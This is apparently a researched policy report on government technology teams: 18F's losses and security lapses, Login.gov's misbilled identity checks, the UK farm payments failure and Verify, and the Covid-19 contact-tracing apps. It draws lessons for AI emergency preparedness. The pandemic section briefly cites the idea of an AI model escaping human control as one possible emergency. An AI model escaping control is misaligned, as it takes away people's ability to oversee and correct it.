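GSA's inspector general began looking into 18F in December 2015, after several senior GSA officials raised concerns. By the end of June 2016, 18F had spent $31.66 million more than it had earned. It kept hiring despite these losses and despite falling far short of its revenue forecasts every year. For fiscal 2016 it predicted $84.2 million in revenue, and after nine months it had $27.8 million.

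The inspector general emphasized that staff billed clients for only 48% of their time. That was only slightly below the 50 to 53% at which 18F's pricing assumed it could break even, and some of the unbilled time was leave. Some of the other examples were trivial, such as two office chat bots that took about 20 hours to make. The hiring was more serious, because managers kept adding people for demand that did not turn into income.

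Responsibility for the money was also split. Thomas Sharpe, the head of GSA's acquisition service, was legally accountable for the fund, but 18F had belonged to another part of GSA since November 2013. Sharpe recommended at least three times that hiring be paused, but GSA's administrator, Denise Turner Roth, decided against it. In February 2016, 18F's director of operations wrote that "there are some of us that don't give rip about the losses".

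Half of 18F's 202 agreements covered periods that began before everyone had signed. GSA's lawyers warned the team at least 22 times not to work without a signed agreement. The 18F official in charge of agreements replied that signatures took between 35 and 65 days and that clients often needed help immediately. That was a fair complaint, but by starting early 18F risked losing between $1.3 million and $4.4 million in fees.

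18F accepted the findings on the day they came out. In *Embracing opportunities to improve and innovate* (2016), it announced an outside review of its finances, legal checks on agreements, and monthly billing. It also pointed to a 69% rise in revenue and promised to cover its costs by 2019. That rise would still have left revenue at less than half of the year's forecast, and the inspector general had found that in July managers moved their own target to 2020. GSA's leaders defended the losses as an investment, noting that other programmes the fund paid for also lost money at first.

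In April 2017 Horne (2017), GSA's acting administrator, responded to a whistleblower's allegations. He reported that GSA could lawfully pay for the team from the fund, but that the team's leaders had committed gross mismanagement and broken the Economy Act, which governs work that one agency does for another. He did not find gross waste or abuse of authority.

### Security and Login.gov

A second inquiry, by GSA OIG (2017), found that GSA had not approved 86% of the software 18F was using. None of 18F's 18 information systems was properly authorised for the whole period the inspectors examined, and at least two held personal information. 18F had created its own approval process, and its director of infrastructure had appointed himself 18F's security officer. The inspector general also blamed GSA's IT department for failing to enforce its rules.

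18F's defenders replied that the auditors had confused security with paperwork. Snow, by then a former director, called 18F's actual security "exemplary" in Nextgov's *Auditor Thrashes 18F for IT Security Vulnerabilities, 18F Staffers Shoot Back* (2017). A staff member said the auditors had never assessed whether 18F's own vetting worked.

This defence is reasonable for a tool that schedules tweets but much weaker for systems that hold personal data. A mistake in 18F's settings for Slack, an office messaging service, had exposed personal information to people without permission to see it. 18F had said in a blog post that, as far as it knew, this had not happened, and it did not correct the post after GSA's IT staff found otherwise.

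Login.gov gives people one account for many government websites. 18F developed it, and GSA launched it in 2017 under 18F's parent division, Technology Transformation Services. Federal standards define several levels of proof that a user is who they claim to be. The first level requires no check of the user's claim. The second requires evidence and a physical or biometric comparison, for example between a selfie and the photograph on a driving licence.

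Login.gov did not make that comparison, but GSA sold it to agencies as meeting the second level. According to GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), GSA's inspector general reported in March 2023 that officials at Login.gov and its parent division learned in 2020 that the service fell short but kept charging for it. The bills came to more than $10 million by May 2022, and GSA sent some of them after telling its customers that the service fell short.

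At a House hearing that month, Hashmi (2023), the GSA commissioner responsible for the service, thanked the inspector general for the review. Biometric Update's *GSA defends Login.gov fraud protections, still considering biometrics* reported that none of the employees who had misled customers still worked at GSA.

This was the most serious finding against GSA's technologists, although it concerned their parent division more than 18F itself. It also shows the limits of the argument that compliance is different from security, because here the missing requirement was the security check. Customers could not see from outside that the check was missing, and an agency that relies on somebody else's AI evaluation is in much the same position.

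Login.gov survived, and 21 of the 24 largest agencies were using it by October 2024. Sixteen said it had improved their operations, but 12 complained that it still did not meet the standard. Between 2020 and 2023, federal agencies spent nearly $210 million on commercial identity checks and $32.5 million on Login.gov, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity*.

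### Who objected, and with what reason

Agency technology chiefs had a good case in their dispute with the digital teams. Federal law makes an agency's chief information officer (CIO) responsible for its technology, including any project that an outside team joins. GAO found that only one of four agencies planning their own digital service teams had defined how the team and the CIO should work together. By 2021 the three agencies that had such teams had all done so, and at Veterans Affairs the team had moved into the CIO's own organisation. The dispute seems to have been mostly about unclear authority, since clearer rules dealt with it. The digital teams' manner added to the friction. Federal News Network wrote of a "smug attitude" at 18F that many people in and out of government saw across the digital services movement.

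The auditors were right about Login.gov and about 18F's forecasts and unsigned agreements. They had a weaker case for demanding that the Digital Service set measurable goals for the whole organisation. The service preferred to report the results of each project, and OMB said in 2022 and again in 2024 that it would do nothing more. Judging a team by its projects makes sense when the projects differ so much, but it works only if someone independent checks the results. Few projects got a study as careful as the one on Medicaid renewals.

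Contractors had the clearest interest in protecting their territory. Eaves and Hartley say contractors lobbied against 18F, though a founder of 18F is not a neutral source. In the Medicaid project, some contractors stopped insisting that a change was impossible once an engineer asked them to explain why. They had one legitimate complaint, though they seldom made it publicly. GSA kept 18F's prices low, partly to avoid discouraging demand, and the fund covered the losses. Private competitors could not have sustained such losses for long.

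Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016) reported that members of Congress wanted to know why the government needed two such teams. The question was sensible, as 18F was losing about $1 million a month at the time. Eaves and Hartley argue that the two teams came to complement each other, with the Digital Service handling emergencies and 18F preventing them. By 2025 the objections had become more ideological. Some critics on the right called 18F a nest of left-wing activists, and better accounts or clearer contracts could not have resolved that complaint.

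### The takeover and the closure

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order renaming the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, which kept the initials USDS. The order gave the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk, an existing White House office that sent technologists into agencies.

The Digital Service had been larger than ever and was getting far more requests for help than it could meet, according to USDS's *2024 Impact Report* (2024). In February 2025 its new leaders dismissed about 40 of its staff, and 21 more resigned together on 25 February. Farrell and many other technologists also resigned. GSA closed 18F at the start of March and dismissed its entire staff of roughly 90, down from 201 nine years earlier.

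Both units had depended on political favour from the beginning, and they survived the changes of president in 2017 and 2021. Once they lost that favour, very little protected them. Congress had funded the Digital Service every year without passing a law defining its role, so an executive order was enough to rename it and change its purpose. The fund meant to carry 18F through changes of administration protected its income, but GSA could still abolish the team. Term appointments probably made the dismissals easier too.

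A statute would have given the units a defined duty that Congress and the courts could hold the administration to. It would not have guaranteed their survival, since the same administration dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency, although Congress had established it in law. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, a smaller program that places technologists in agencies for short periods, had a basis in statute by 2017, but 18F never did.

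The work that lasted was mostly work the two units had already handed over. The Web Design System, Cloud.gov and Login.gov belonged to 18F's parent division, and the Medicaid corrections belonged to the states. The Digital Service brought in more than 700 technologists in its first ten years, and over 100 of them stayed on in permanent agency jobs, according to USDS's *10 Years of the U.S. Digital Service*.

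Much of AI preparedness would be harder to hand over in this way. A corrected renewal rule keeps working after its author leaves, but a team that tests frontier models has to keep devising new tests, because the old ones are soon of little use as the models improve.

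## The UK Government Digital Service: farm payments and Verify

The British government set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011, three years before either American team, and placed it in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Under rules known as spending controls, other departments needed the Cabinet Office's approval for large technology projects, and GDS could use that approval to stop a project or change its design. In 2013–14 it stopped the energy department from setting up a new website to publicise the Green Deal, an energy-saving policy, according to UKAuthority's *Big savings claimed for Government Digital Service*. Neither American team had this power, so the US Digital Service had to persuade agencies to cooperate.

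### Replacing hundreds of websites

Its first big success was GOV.UK, a single website for the whole government. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur advising ministers, had proposed it in 2010. The first prototype cost £261,000 and persuaded ministers to pay for a public trial version, according to the Economics Observatory. Persuading departments to switch off their own sites was harder. Mike Bracken, GDS's founder, got the Treasury to let departments keep whatever they saved by closing a site, while the Cabinet Office paid for GOV.UK. The offer was attractive because budgets were shrinking.

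By the end of December 2014, 312 departments, agencies and other public bodies had moved to GOV.UK, according to Defra digital's *Making GOV.UK* (2015). Staff rewrote the agencies' pages around what readers needed to find out or do, and *300+ websites to just 1 in 15 months* (2014) says this changed how policy teams wrote for the public. The move finished nine months late, which the 2014 annual report on the *Government Digital Strategy* attributes to a shortage of staff, and 70 of the more complex sites needed extra features such as specialised search tools. The Cabinet Office claimed that closing sites had saved departments more than £60 million in 2013–14 alone.

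The problem suited GDS well, with advantages that farm subsidies almost entirely lacked. Every department published information, so one solution could serve nearly all of them, and the few bodies with unusual needs could apply for an exemption. GDS's own staff could do most of the design and programming, while departments supplied the facts. The old sites stayed up until the new one was ready. An editor could correct a confusing page in an afternoon, and nobody lost a payment in the meantime.

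### Subsidies, maps and penalties

While the UK belonged to the European Union, English farmers and landowners received about £1.8 billion a year under the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm subsidies. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) was responsible for the policy in England, and its Rural Payments Agency made the payments. Most of the money went on a basic payment that depended on how much eligible land a farmer had and what covered it. The rest paid for environmental work and rural development.

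The EU rewrote the rules about every seven years. The version that took effect in 2014 was the most complex yet, and Defra started building the system to apply it before all the details were available. Farmers had to claim by 15 May 2015, and the agency could start paying them on 1 December. The main account of what followed is the National Audit Office's *Early review of the Common Agricultural Policy Delivery Programme* (2015). The office, which audits government spending for Parliament, interviewed 32 officials and observers for the review.

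If European auditors found that a country had paid late, misread a rule or checked claims badly, the European Commission could withhold part of that country's funding. Farmers still received their payments, and the British Treasury covered the shortfall. These penalties had cost England £642 million for the years 2005 to 2014, about four times the planned cost of the new system. Most of them came from problems with a computer system that Defra had introduced in 2005, before GDS existed.

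Accurate land records therefore mattered more than a good website. The agency checked each claim against its digital map of every parcel of land. At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, an MP with many farmers in her constituency, described a whole payment put on hold by a letter about a corner of a field that had apparently become a wood (*Oral evidence*, 2015). At the same hearing, Mark Grimshaw, the payments agency's chief executive, said the Commission did not require an online service and was content with paper. A claim based on a wrong map could lead to a penalty even if it had been easy to submit.

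Going online was still a reasonable aim, because staff had processed much of the old scheme by hand and their mistakes had caused some of the penalties. But the agency wanted correct payments first, while the Cabinet Office also wanted to encourage innovation, cut costs and spread new methods across government. The two never agreed on an order of priorities.

### Seven changes at once

Defra had planned to replace its old systems and hire an outside company to connect the parts. The Cabinet Office reviewed the plan in early 2013 and approved the money on condition that Defra changed the plan. The programme became one of 25 "digital exemplars", projects meant to show other departments how to work. The National Audit Office counted seven fundamental changes, including an agreement to use Verify, GDS's new online identity check.

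| Change | What it meant for the programme | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agile development | Build the website and mapping tools in short cycles, with frequent revisions | Defra and the agency had never worked this way, and GDS's guidance on overseeing it came out only in June 2014 |
| Digital by default | Require all farmers to register and apply online | 15% of farm businesses had no internet access |
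| Verify | Use GDS's identity check for registration | It could confirm the identity of only 75% of the UK population |
| Smaller suppliers | Divide the work among more small and medium-sized firms | Some firms lacked staff, and suppliers worked in isolation |
| Systems integration | Connect the suppliers' work without an outside integrator | Defra did not have the skills |
| G-Cloud | Buy through a new government catalogue of cloud services | Standard contract terms were hard to adapt, which delayed hosting |
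| Platform as a service | Develop and run the software on a ready-made cloud platform | Defra had no experience of one |

Each change had some merit, but the National Audit Office doubted that all seven suited the service or that either department understood the effect of making them together. The Cabinet Office produced no evidence that the changes would save money. Many Defra staff thought the changes raised the overall risk of failure, but the department did not. Defra had no contingency plan for the whole programme because many people saw having one as an admission of failure.

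GDS had promised "key people resources" in a written agreement of January 2013, without saying how many people or for how long. Defra and the payments agency found the help patchy. GDS staff came and went, and offered little insight into using agile methods on a programme of this size.

### Nobody to join the parts together

HealthCare.gov had also launched without a systems integrator, but the cause was clearer in England. Defra had hired an outside integrator, and the spending controls ended the arrangement because the Cabinet Office wanted to limit daily rates and avoid depending on one large supplier. Defra then took over the integration work but could not staff it, because civil service pay was too low, the work was in Reading, and some recruits left.

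Bronwyn Hill, formerly Defra's top official, attributed the programme's skills shortage to a very competitive market for computing skills. Simon Helps, the National Audit Office's director for the study, replied that programme staff had described a narrower problem. They had needed a few exceptional integration specialists but could not hire them because of limits on pay. GDS could not supply them either. People inside and outside the programme had been warning of the shortage since February 2013, and the auditors called the missing skills "a central cause" of the programme's failure two years later.

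Defra's choice of software for calculating payments made integration harder, which was a known drawback. It bought the software from Abaco, an Italian company whose product had helped other countries avoid penalties. GDS advised against the purchase and was right to worry about connecting the software to a website, though Defra had chosen well for accuracy. Liam Maxwell, the government's chief technology officer, told MPs that Abaco's mapping function failed when too many farmers used it. People trying to resize a field on the screen would open another window, which added to the load. But Abaco's calculation software later worked out the payments well enough for the agency to pay 33,736 farmers on the first possible day.

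### Four leaders and a return to paper

Between May 2014 and May 2015 the programme had four senior responsible owners, the officials accountable for a major project. Ian Trenholm of Defra, who had championed the digital agenda, left the civil service in May 2014. Norma Wood, an experienced project manager, was the interim owner and concentrated on integrating the programme's parts. Maxwell, who worked at GDS, replaced her in October, which he says was about eight weeks before the launch, and concentrated on users and the website. Grimshaw formally took over in May 2015 and turned to paying farmers and limiting penalties.

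These changes disrupted testing. In September 2014, Wood's team had introduced a single plan for integrating and testing the whole system. It fell out of use in November, around the time the programme abandoned end-to-end testing to concentrate on the website. Maxwell told MPs that there had been no working end-to-end process when he arrived, and admitted that performance testing came too late.

Relations between GDS and the payments agency were bad throughout. The National Audit Office described "deep and persistent personal rifts" among senior people, and the secretary of state once had to intervene before the agency would release information to GDS staff. Maxwell explained that the programme team worked on a different floor, dressed differently and reported progress differently. Officials told the auditors they held back concerns for fear of seeming "not on board".

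Registration went wrong first. Verify depended partly on credit records, photo-card driving licences and financial products, which many farmers lacked. The Verify team had told Defra to offer another way to register, and the programme's own researchers had raised serious concerns in early 2014. But Defra opened registration in October with Verify as the only option. In November it went back to the agency's old process, supported by a helpline and drop-in centres.

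In January 2015 the claims website failed GDS's assessment of digital services, but the programme released it anyway as the only way to apply. Problems grew as more farmers logged on. Engineers tried on three successive weekends to repair the link between the website and the calculation software, and in March Maxwell decided to stop. Farmers whose claims had not changed could confirm them by email, and agents for larger farms used a separate online tool. Many others received partly completed paper forms, which staff typed into the system. The government lent 150 apprentices to help.

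The National Audit Office called the switch "speedy and effective", and it probably saved the first year's payments, but it also introduced errors. The agency estimated that typing mistakes affected 21% of claims, although not all of them changed the amount due. The EU had extended the deadline to 15 June, and drop-in centres stayed open until midnight that day.

The forecast cost rose from £155 million to £215 million by September 2015, even though Defra had reduced the system's scope. The new figure excluded some recovery costs. The agency started £200 million of environmental payments in October instead of August. On 1 December it paid 38% of farmers their basic payment, compared with 95% on the first day a year earlier.

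### Blame and replies

The National Audit Office blamed several bodies, but most of its findings concerned Defra. The department had planned to buy a computer system without working out how the organisations using it should change, and had no proper description of the new way of working until January 2015. It was slow to prepare for higher penalties, took on systems integration without the skills, and failed to stop its leaders fighting. The payments agency shared responsibility for the rifts and poor collaboration. GDS encouraged new methods but did not provide the support they required. The auditors thought the Cabinet Office should be properly accountable for delivery whenever it forces big changes on a programme.

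Hill told the Public Accounts Committee that "the buck stops with me" and that the plan may have been too ambitious. Her successor, Clare Moriarty, said Defra should have set aside more money for unexpected costs. Grimshaw said the seven changes had put Defra at the "bleeding edge", and regretted failing to explain why the checks on payments mattered more than the website.

Maxwell replied that 20 of the 25 exemplars had succeeded within two years, and that Defra's technology leadership was weaker than other departments'. He also pointed to online voter registration, which involved 46 million people and 400 councils, and whose team had walked through the whole process very early. His comparison suggests that size alone did not defeat the farm programme. However, GDS had approved the farm exemplar too. When David Mowat, an MP on the committee, said that checking Defra's capability should have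 been part of the 2013 review, Maxwell agreed. Mowat had described GDS's position as "power without responsibility", and when he warned of the risk of power without accountability, Maxwell said there "definitely is" one.

The Public Accounts Committee was harsher on GDS than the auditors had been. In *The Common Agricultural Policy Delivery Programme* (2016), it concluded that GDS had been created to improve such projects but had "hindered delivery" of this one. In the committee's *Farmers and taxpayers failed by dysfunctional leadership* (2016), its chair, Meg Hillier, called it wrong-headed to use the programme as a "digital testing ground".

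The verdict is fair about the seven changes but does not fully explain the failure. Defra had also mishandled the 2005 system, without GDS's involvement. Many other EU countries struggled so much with the new rules that the Commission suspended its penalties for late payment for several months in 2016. Some delay was likely whoever designed the website.

### What the 2016 figures add

The National Audit Office's follow-up review, *Progress on the Common Agricultural Policy Delivery Programme* (2016), found that the agency had paid 51% of farmers by the end of December 2015 and 84% by the end of March, against a March target of at least 92%. That left 14,300 farmers unpaid. Some waited more than 16 months between payments that should have come yearly, according to Wired-Gov's *Rural Payments Agency must pay farmers in December 2016* (2016). The agency made hardship payments to 580 farmers.

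The payments were late for reasons that had little to do with the website. The system could not yet process inspection results, which held up 5,700 of the unpaid claims. Another 3,600 involved common land, where a court ruling had made each farmer's payment depend on the claims of everyone else who used the same common. The agency also had no record of the land cover on about 200,000 parcels, because the old scheme had not required one. It had to pay some claims in part and correct them later. By October 2016 it had found that it had underpaid at least 10,500 farmers by a total of £27.4 million. MPs on another committee later linked the delays to the agency's mapping technology, as Civil Service World's *MPs question Defra's ability to handle Brexit after rural payments fiasco* reported.

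In 2016 about 80% of farmers applied online. GDS had largely withdrawn by then, and the agency had gone back to releasing software in larger, less frequent batches. It kept agile methods for writing software but managed the programme in ways its staff knew. The agency told the National Audit Office that GDS's withdrawal had made this possible. It also had another year to finish the work and expected less of the website than in 2015, so the improvement does not show how much GDS had been holding it back. Defra planned to spend £45 million on improving mapping data, which had been the largest source of penalties in recent years.

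### Verify

GDS intended Verify as the standard way to prove identity to any government service online, not only farm payments. A user chose a company, such as Barclays, Experian or the Post Office, to check their identity. The company compared the person's details with passport and driving licence records, its own data and credit histories, and then issued a login. The government service then had to match that person to its own records before letting them in, so an applicant could fail at either stage.

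The results come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019).

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 17 by March 2018; 19 by February 2019 |
| Success rate for sign-ups | 90% | 48% in February 2019 |
| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million, by GDS's 2019 estimate |
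| Charges to public bodies, 2017–18 | £19 million | £1.3 million billed |

The 48% figure overstates how well Verify worked, because it leaves out people who gave up before choosing a company. It also counts as successes people whom the government service then failed to match, which happened to 8.3% of successful applicants at the driver licensing agency.

The benefits estimate is also doubtful, and the auditors could not reproduce it. It included £37 million a year that GDS said it had saved the Department for Work and Pensions, which did not have to build its own identity check for Universal Credit, the main working-age welfare benefit. But only 38% of Universal Credit claimants could prove their identity through Verify, compared with 90% in the department's original plan. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years on checking identities by other means. By September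 2018, GDS had spent at least £154 million on Verify and its predecessor.

### Why departments stayed away

GDS and the Cabinet Office did not require departments to use Verify early on, and 11 of the 19 connected services offered another way to log in. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), had its own login system, Government Gateway. It told the auditors that Verify could not handle businesses, or agents such as accountants who act for other people. HMRC also needed to move customers online quickly, and early versions of Verify did little to help.

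Verify also worked badly for some of the people departments most needed to reach. The companies checking identities could not use tax or benefit records, so they had difficulty with people who lacked a passport, a driving licence or much of a credit history. Universal Credit claimants had trouble in 2018, much as farmers had in 2014. People whose checks failed had to go back to the department's own staff, so a department that joined could end up paying for two systems.

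Funding was also a problem for GDS. The Cabinet Office had paid for GOV.UK while departments kept the savings. For Verify, GDS planned to charge departments £1.20 a year for each user. The companies' price for a new identity check was supposed to fall as user numbers grew, but the expected growth never came and the price stayed above £20. Only HMRC paid its invoices. Six other bodies owed a total of £2 million, though one of their invoices had gone to the wrong address.

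GDS's forecast may have been wrong from the start. GDS later reviewed the 46 services it had expected to join Verify and judged that 18 had not yet moved online, 14 no longer needed an online identity check and 6 had closed. Surveying departments' actual plans in 2016 might have revealed at least some of this. Forcing departments to join would have connected more services, but it would not have helped the people who failed the check. The best evidence of this is the few weeks when Verify was Defra's only route.

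In 2017, government project reviewers called Verify "an innovative technical success" that performed to specification but did not produce the promised benefits. By July 2018, after more than 20 reviews, they recommended closing it as quickly as practicable. That October, the Cabinet Office announced that central funding would end in March 2020. GDS replied to the audit that such challenges were to be expected at the forefront of new technology (Flood, 2019, *Government responds to highly critical GOV.UK Verify audit*). That is true of the technology, but many of the reasons departments gave for not adopting Verify concerned their own customers, and GDS could have learned about those by asking.

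### One Login and the present GDS

GDS is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its replacement for Verify is GOV.UK One Login. In August 2025 One Login had 7.8 million users and 80 live services, according to Biometric Update's *One Login 3 years from completion*. By March 2026 it had 227 services and had confirmed more than 15 million identities, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). Verify had reached about a quarter as many people by early 2019. One Login had passed 23 million users by September 2026, according to Jadhav's *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (2026).

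GDS has changed how it works with the departments that had most trouble with Verify. It spent three years working with HMRC, and since February 2026 some first-time users of HMRC's online services have gone through One Login (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK One Login for HMRC*, 2026). It has also worked with the Department for Work and Pensions on more ways for people to prove their identity. A £4.7 million contract will let people do this with information verified by their bank (McConvey, *UK adds open banking to GOV.UK One Login identity verification*, 2026). GDS still buys specialist checks from companies. The largest of these recent contracts, worth £45 million, went to iProov, which specialises in biometric checks (Telecompaper, *iProov wins GBP 45 mln ID verification contract for One Login service*).

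One Login has weaknesses of its own, including security gaps that most users would never notice. Government reviewers rated confidence in its delivery amber two years running and warned that the programme lacked the capacity to meet its goals. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk One Login yet to meet government cyber security standards* reported that One Login met 21 of the 39 outcomes in the national cyber security framework, up from five a year earlier.

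Ministers dropped a separate plan for a government-issued digital identity in July 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026). A new unit started work on complex public services in January 2026, and GDS's blog post *Testing a different way to improve complex public services* sets out its plans for the next two years.

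## Technologists in the Covid-19 emergency

Most of the teams described so far worked on services that governments had known about for years. In early 2020, governments had weeks to respond to Covid-19, and the threat grew while they were still working out what it was. The pandemic is the closest past comparison for a sudden AI crisis, in which officials might also have to act on poor information, build new tools within a month, and rely on outsiders who had never worked with their agencies.

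The comparison has limits, because Covid-19 was a new disease but a familiar kind of threat. Health workers had traced the contacts of infected people for decades, and still do so routinely for many sexually transmitted infections, according to *Chapter 7* of a technical report by the UK's chief medical officers. Britain and the United States also had standing health agencies, drug regulators and laws for epidemics. Akash Wasil, who led the paper *AI Emergency Preparedness*, argues in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* that scientists understand biological agents far better than frontier models, and that AI could cause several different kinds of emergency, from a terrorist's weapon to a model that escapes human control. Outside technologists who joined the pandemic response could find people who had done the job before, but there may be no such people in an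 AI emergency.

### The first NHS app

In March 2020, academics at the University of Oxford proposed a phone app that would find and warn the contacts of infected people within minutes. They took the idea to NHSX, the technology unit that the health service and the health department ran together. Public Health England, the national disease control agency, sent staff to the first workshop. NHSX's chief executive told the official Covid-19 inquiry that NHSX hired a software consultancy, VMware Pivotal Labs, because the unit had no in-house team capable of such complex work (Gould (2025), in *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould*).

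Phones running the app would broadcast short codes over Bluetooth and record the codes of other phones nearby. NHSX chose a centralised design, in which an infected person's phone sent its record of contacts to a government server, and the server worked out whom to warn. In a decentralised design, the record stays on the phone, which downloads a list of infected users' codes and checks for a match.

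NHSX chose a central server more for public health reasons than for engineering ones. Gould said the anonymised data would have been enormously valuable for tracking the virus and judging the effect of policies. Ministers similarly told Parliament that a central record offered the most flexibility for managing the disease, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The developers also hoped a central server would catch hoaxers, because people would report their own symptoms. The government soon decided to base contact tracing on test results instead, which removed much of that reason, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) pointed out.

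On 10 April, Apple and Google announced a system that would let contact-tracing apps work properly on their phones, but they opened it only to decentralised apps. The companies controlled the phones' software, and Apple's operating system restricted apps' use of Bluetooth when they were not on screen. Gould told MPs on 28 April that waiting for the companies would slow the app "quite considerably", according to Digital Health. NHSX believed it had a way around the restriction. In early May it began a pilot on the Isle of Wight, and at about the same time it started building a second version that used the companies' system.

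Gould says the pilot tested how people would use the app. Separate field trials measured how well it detected contacts. Gould and Bailie (2020) sent ministers the results for both versions on 15 June, in *NHS COVID 19 App*.

| Measure | NHSX's centralised app | Version using Apple and Google's system |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected on iPhones | 4% | 99% |
| Contacts detected on Android phones | 69% | 99% |
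| Distance between phones | Average error of about 0.5 metres with a new algorithm, on simulated data | No estimate of distance, only a score based on signal strength |
| Length of contact | Varied widely between devices and was often too short | Usually 15 minutes for a contact of 12 to 13 minutes |
| Expected launch | Early July | Mid-August |

An iPhone running the NHSX app sent out its own code but did not pick up anyone else's, and repeated attempts to fix this had failed. Neither version was accurate enough to launch. Gould and Bailie, an official at NHS Test and Trace, recommended the later one because they thought its difficulty measuring distance would be easier to fix. On 18 June, Matt Hancock, the health secretary, agreed to switch.

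People outside NHSX saw the problem first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Contact Tracing Apps* reports that Singapore's app originally required iPhone users to keep it open with the phone unlocked, and that Australia's ran into similar trouble. By mid-June, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Austria and Switzerland had either launched apps on the Apple and Google system or were building them. Gould's defence is that NHSX started before that system existed. That is true, but it does not explain why NHSX went ahead with the pilot a month after Apple and Google announced the system.

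Epidemiologists were involved from the first week and got the design they wanted, so the usual criticism of technologist-led projects does not fit this one very well. The scarce skill was detailed knowledge of how iPhones handle Bluetooth, and that may not have been enough without Apple's cooperation. In August, members of the original team told Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, that they had solved the technical problems. The new app's managing director passed the message to the head of NHS Test and Trace but kept to the agreed plan, so the claim did not affect the launch.

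### The second app

That managing director was Simon Thompson, who had worked at Apple and joined from the technology division of the online grocer Ocado. The Swiss engineering company Zühlke wrote the software. *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (Thompson, 2025), his evidence to the inquiry, describes how the team used what it had learned from the first app. The data protection regulator had complained in June that NHSX had not dealt with its concerns properly. The new app avoided many of those concerns because it kept no central record of contacts.

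Thompson wanted at least 40% of smartphone users to install the app, because a contact-tracing app finds a contact only when both people are using it. The best rate he had seen elsewhere was 24%, in Australia. To attract more users, his team added features such as local risk levels, test booking and, copying New Zealand, a way to check in at pubs and other venues.

The team also ran a trial in Newham, a London borough whose residents speak 220 languages. People there often had not heard of the app, doubted that it would protect their privacy or distrusted the government. A Bluetooth test would not have revealed any of these problems. A group within the team covering ethics, accessibility, data protection and clinical approval had the final say on whether any feature could be released, so people who were not engineers could stop a feature.

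The app launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. By 13 October, people had downloaded it 17.5 million times, and 46% of eligible adult smartphone users had it.

### How many infections it prevented

The main evaluation, *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021), estimated that about 16.5 million people used the app regularly, 28% of the population. By the end of December 2020, the app had sent 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people warned later tested positive, close to the 6.9% that human tracers found among close contacts. The app warned an average of 4.4 contacts per infected user who agreed to share the result, compared with 1.8 for human tracers.

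Estimating from those numbers how many infections were prevented was harder, and the researchers did it in two ways. They first built a model from the number of warnings, the chance that a warned person was infected, the delay before the warning and how well people quarantined. The quarantine input was the weakest. In one set of surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while another found adherence above 80%. The researchers assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of onward infections.

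Their second method, which did not depend on that assumption, compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar numbers of cases before the launch but different levels of app use. Places with many users tended to be richer and more rural, so the researchers adjusted for this. They could not rule out that people who installed the app were also more careful in other ways, which would make the second estimate too high.

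The table also includes an estimate for the whole first year from a later paper, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*.

| Method | Period | Cases averted (range) | Deaths averted (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of warnings and quarantine | October to December 2020 | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) |
| Comparison of neighbouring areas | October to December 2020 | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
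| Model of warnings and quarantine | September 2020 to September 2021 | 1 million (450,000–1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) |

England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases in the first of these periods, so the central estimates imply that the app prevented 13% to 24% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. Wymant and colleagues thought the truth probably lay between their two figures. Some of them had an interest in the app's success. Christophe Fraser was one of the Oxford academics who first proposed it, Mark Briers improved its distance measurements, and a third author worked for Zühlke. But they published their method and admitted that they had no randomised trial, and even their lowest figure is a large benefit from software that cost £35 million in 2020–21.

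A similar model gave a much smaller figure for Canada, whose app also used the Apple and Google system. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimated that the app averted about 6,300 to 10,900 cases in six provinces from March to mid-July 2021. The periods and populations differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reminder that an app's effect depends heavily on how many people use it, how much virus is circulating and how quickly people can get tested.

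The app team had no control over much of the British system. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. According to a summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the country had developed a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and had stopped widespread community testing by March. People told to isolate also received too little money and practical help.

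The national service initially led contact tracing as well. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), it gradually became clear that local health teams were better placed to lead it for straightforward cases. Directors of public health, who run these services in local councils, still want local data down to postcode level, as their association argued in its response to the Inquiry's report (De Souza (2026), in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*).

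### Operation Warp Speed

Software engineers played only a small part in Operation Warp Speed, the most successful of the three efforts. The American health and defence departments set it up in May 2020 to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, an immunologist who had led vaccine research at the drug company GSK, was its chief adviser. General Gustave Perna, who had run the US Army's supply command, was its chief operating officer.

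The scientific side had to decide which vaccines to back before anyone knew which would work. It chose six candidates that used three different technologies, so that the failure of one technology would not end the programme. The companies started large-scale manufacturing while their clinical trials were still running, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). If a trial had failed, they would have thrown the doses away, but waiting for the results would have delayed the vaccines by months. Some animal studies and phases of human trials overlapped too. GAO concluded that development had otherwise followed traditional practice, and every company still tested its vaccine on a small group before a large one.

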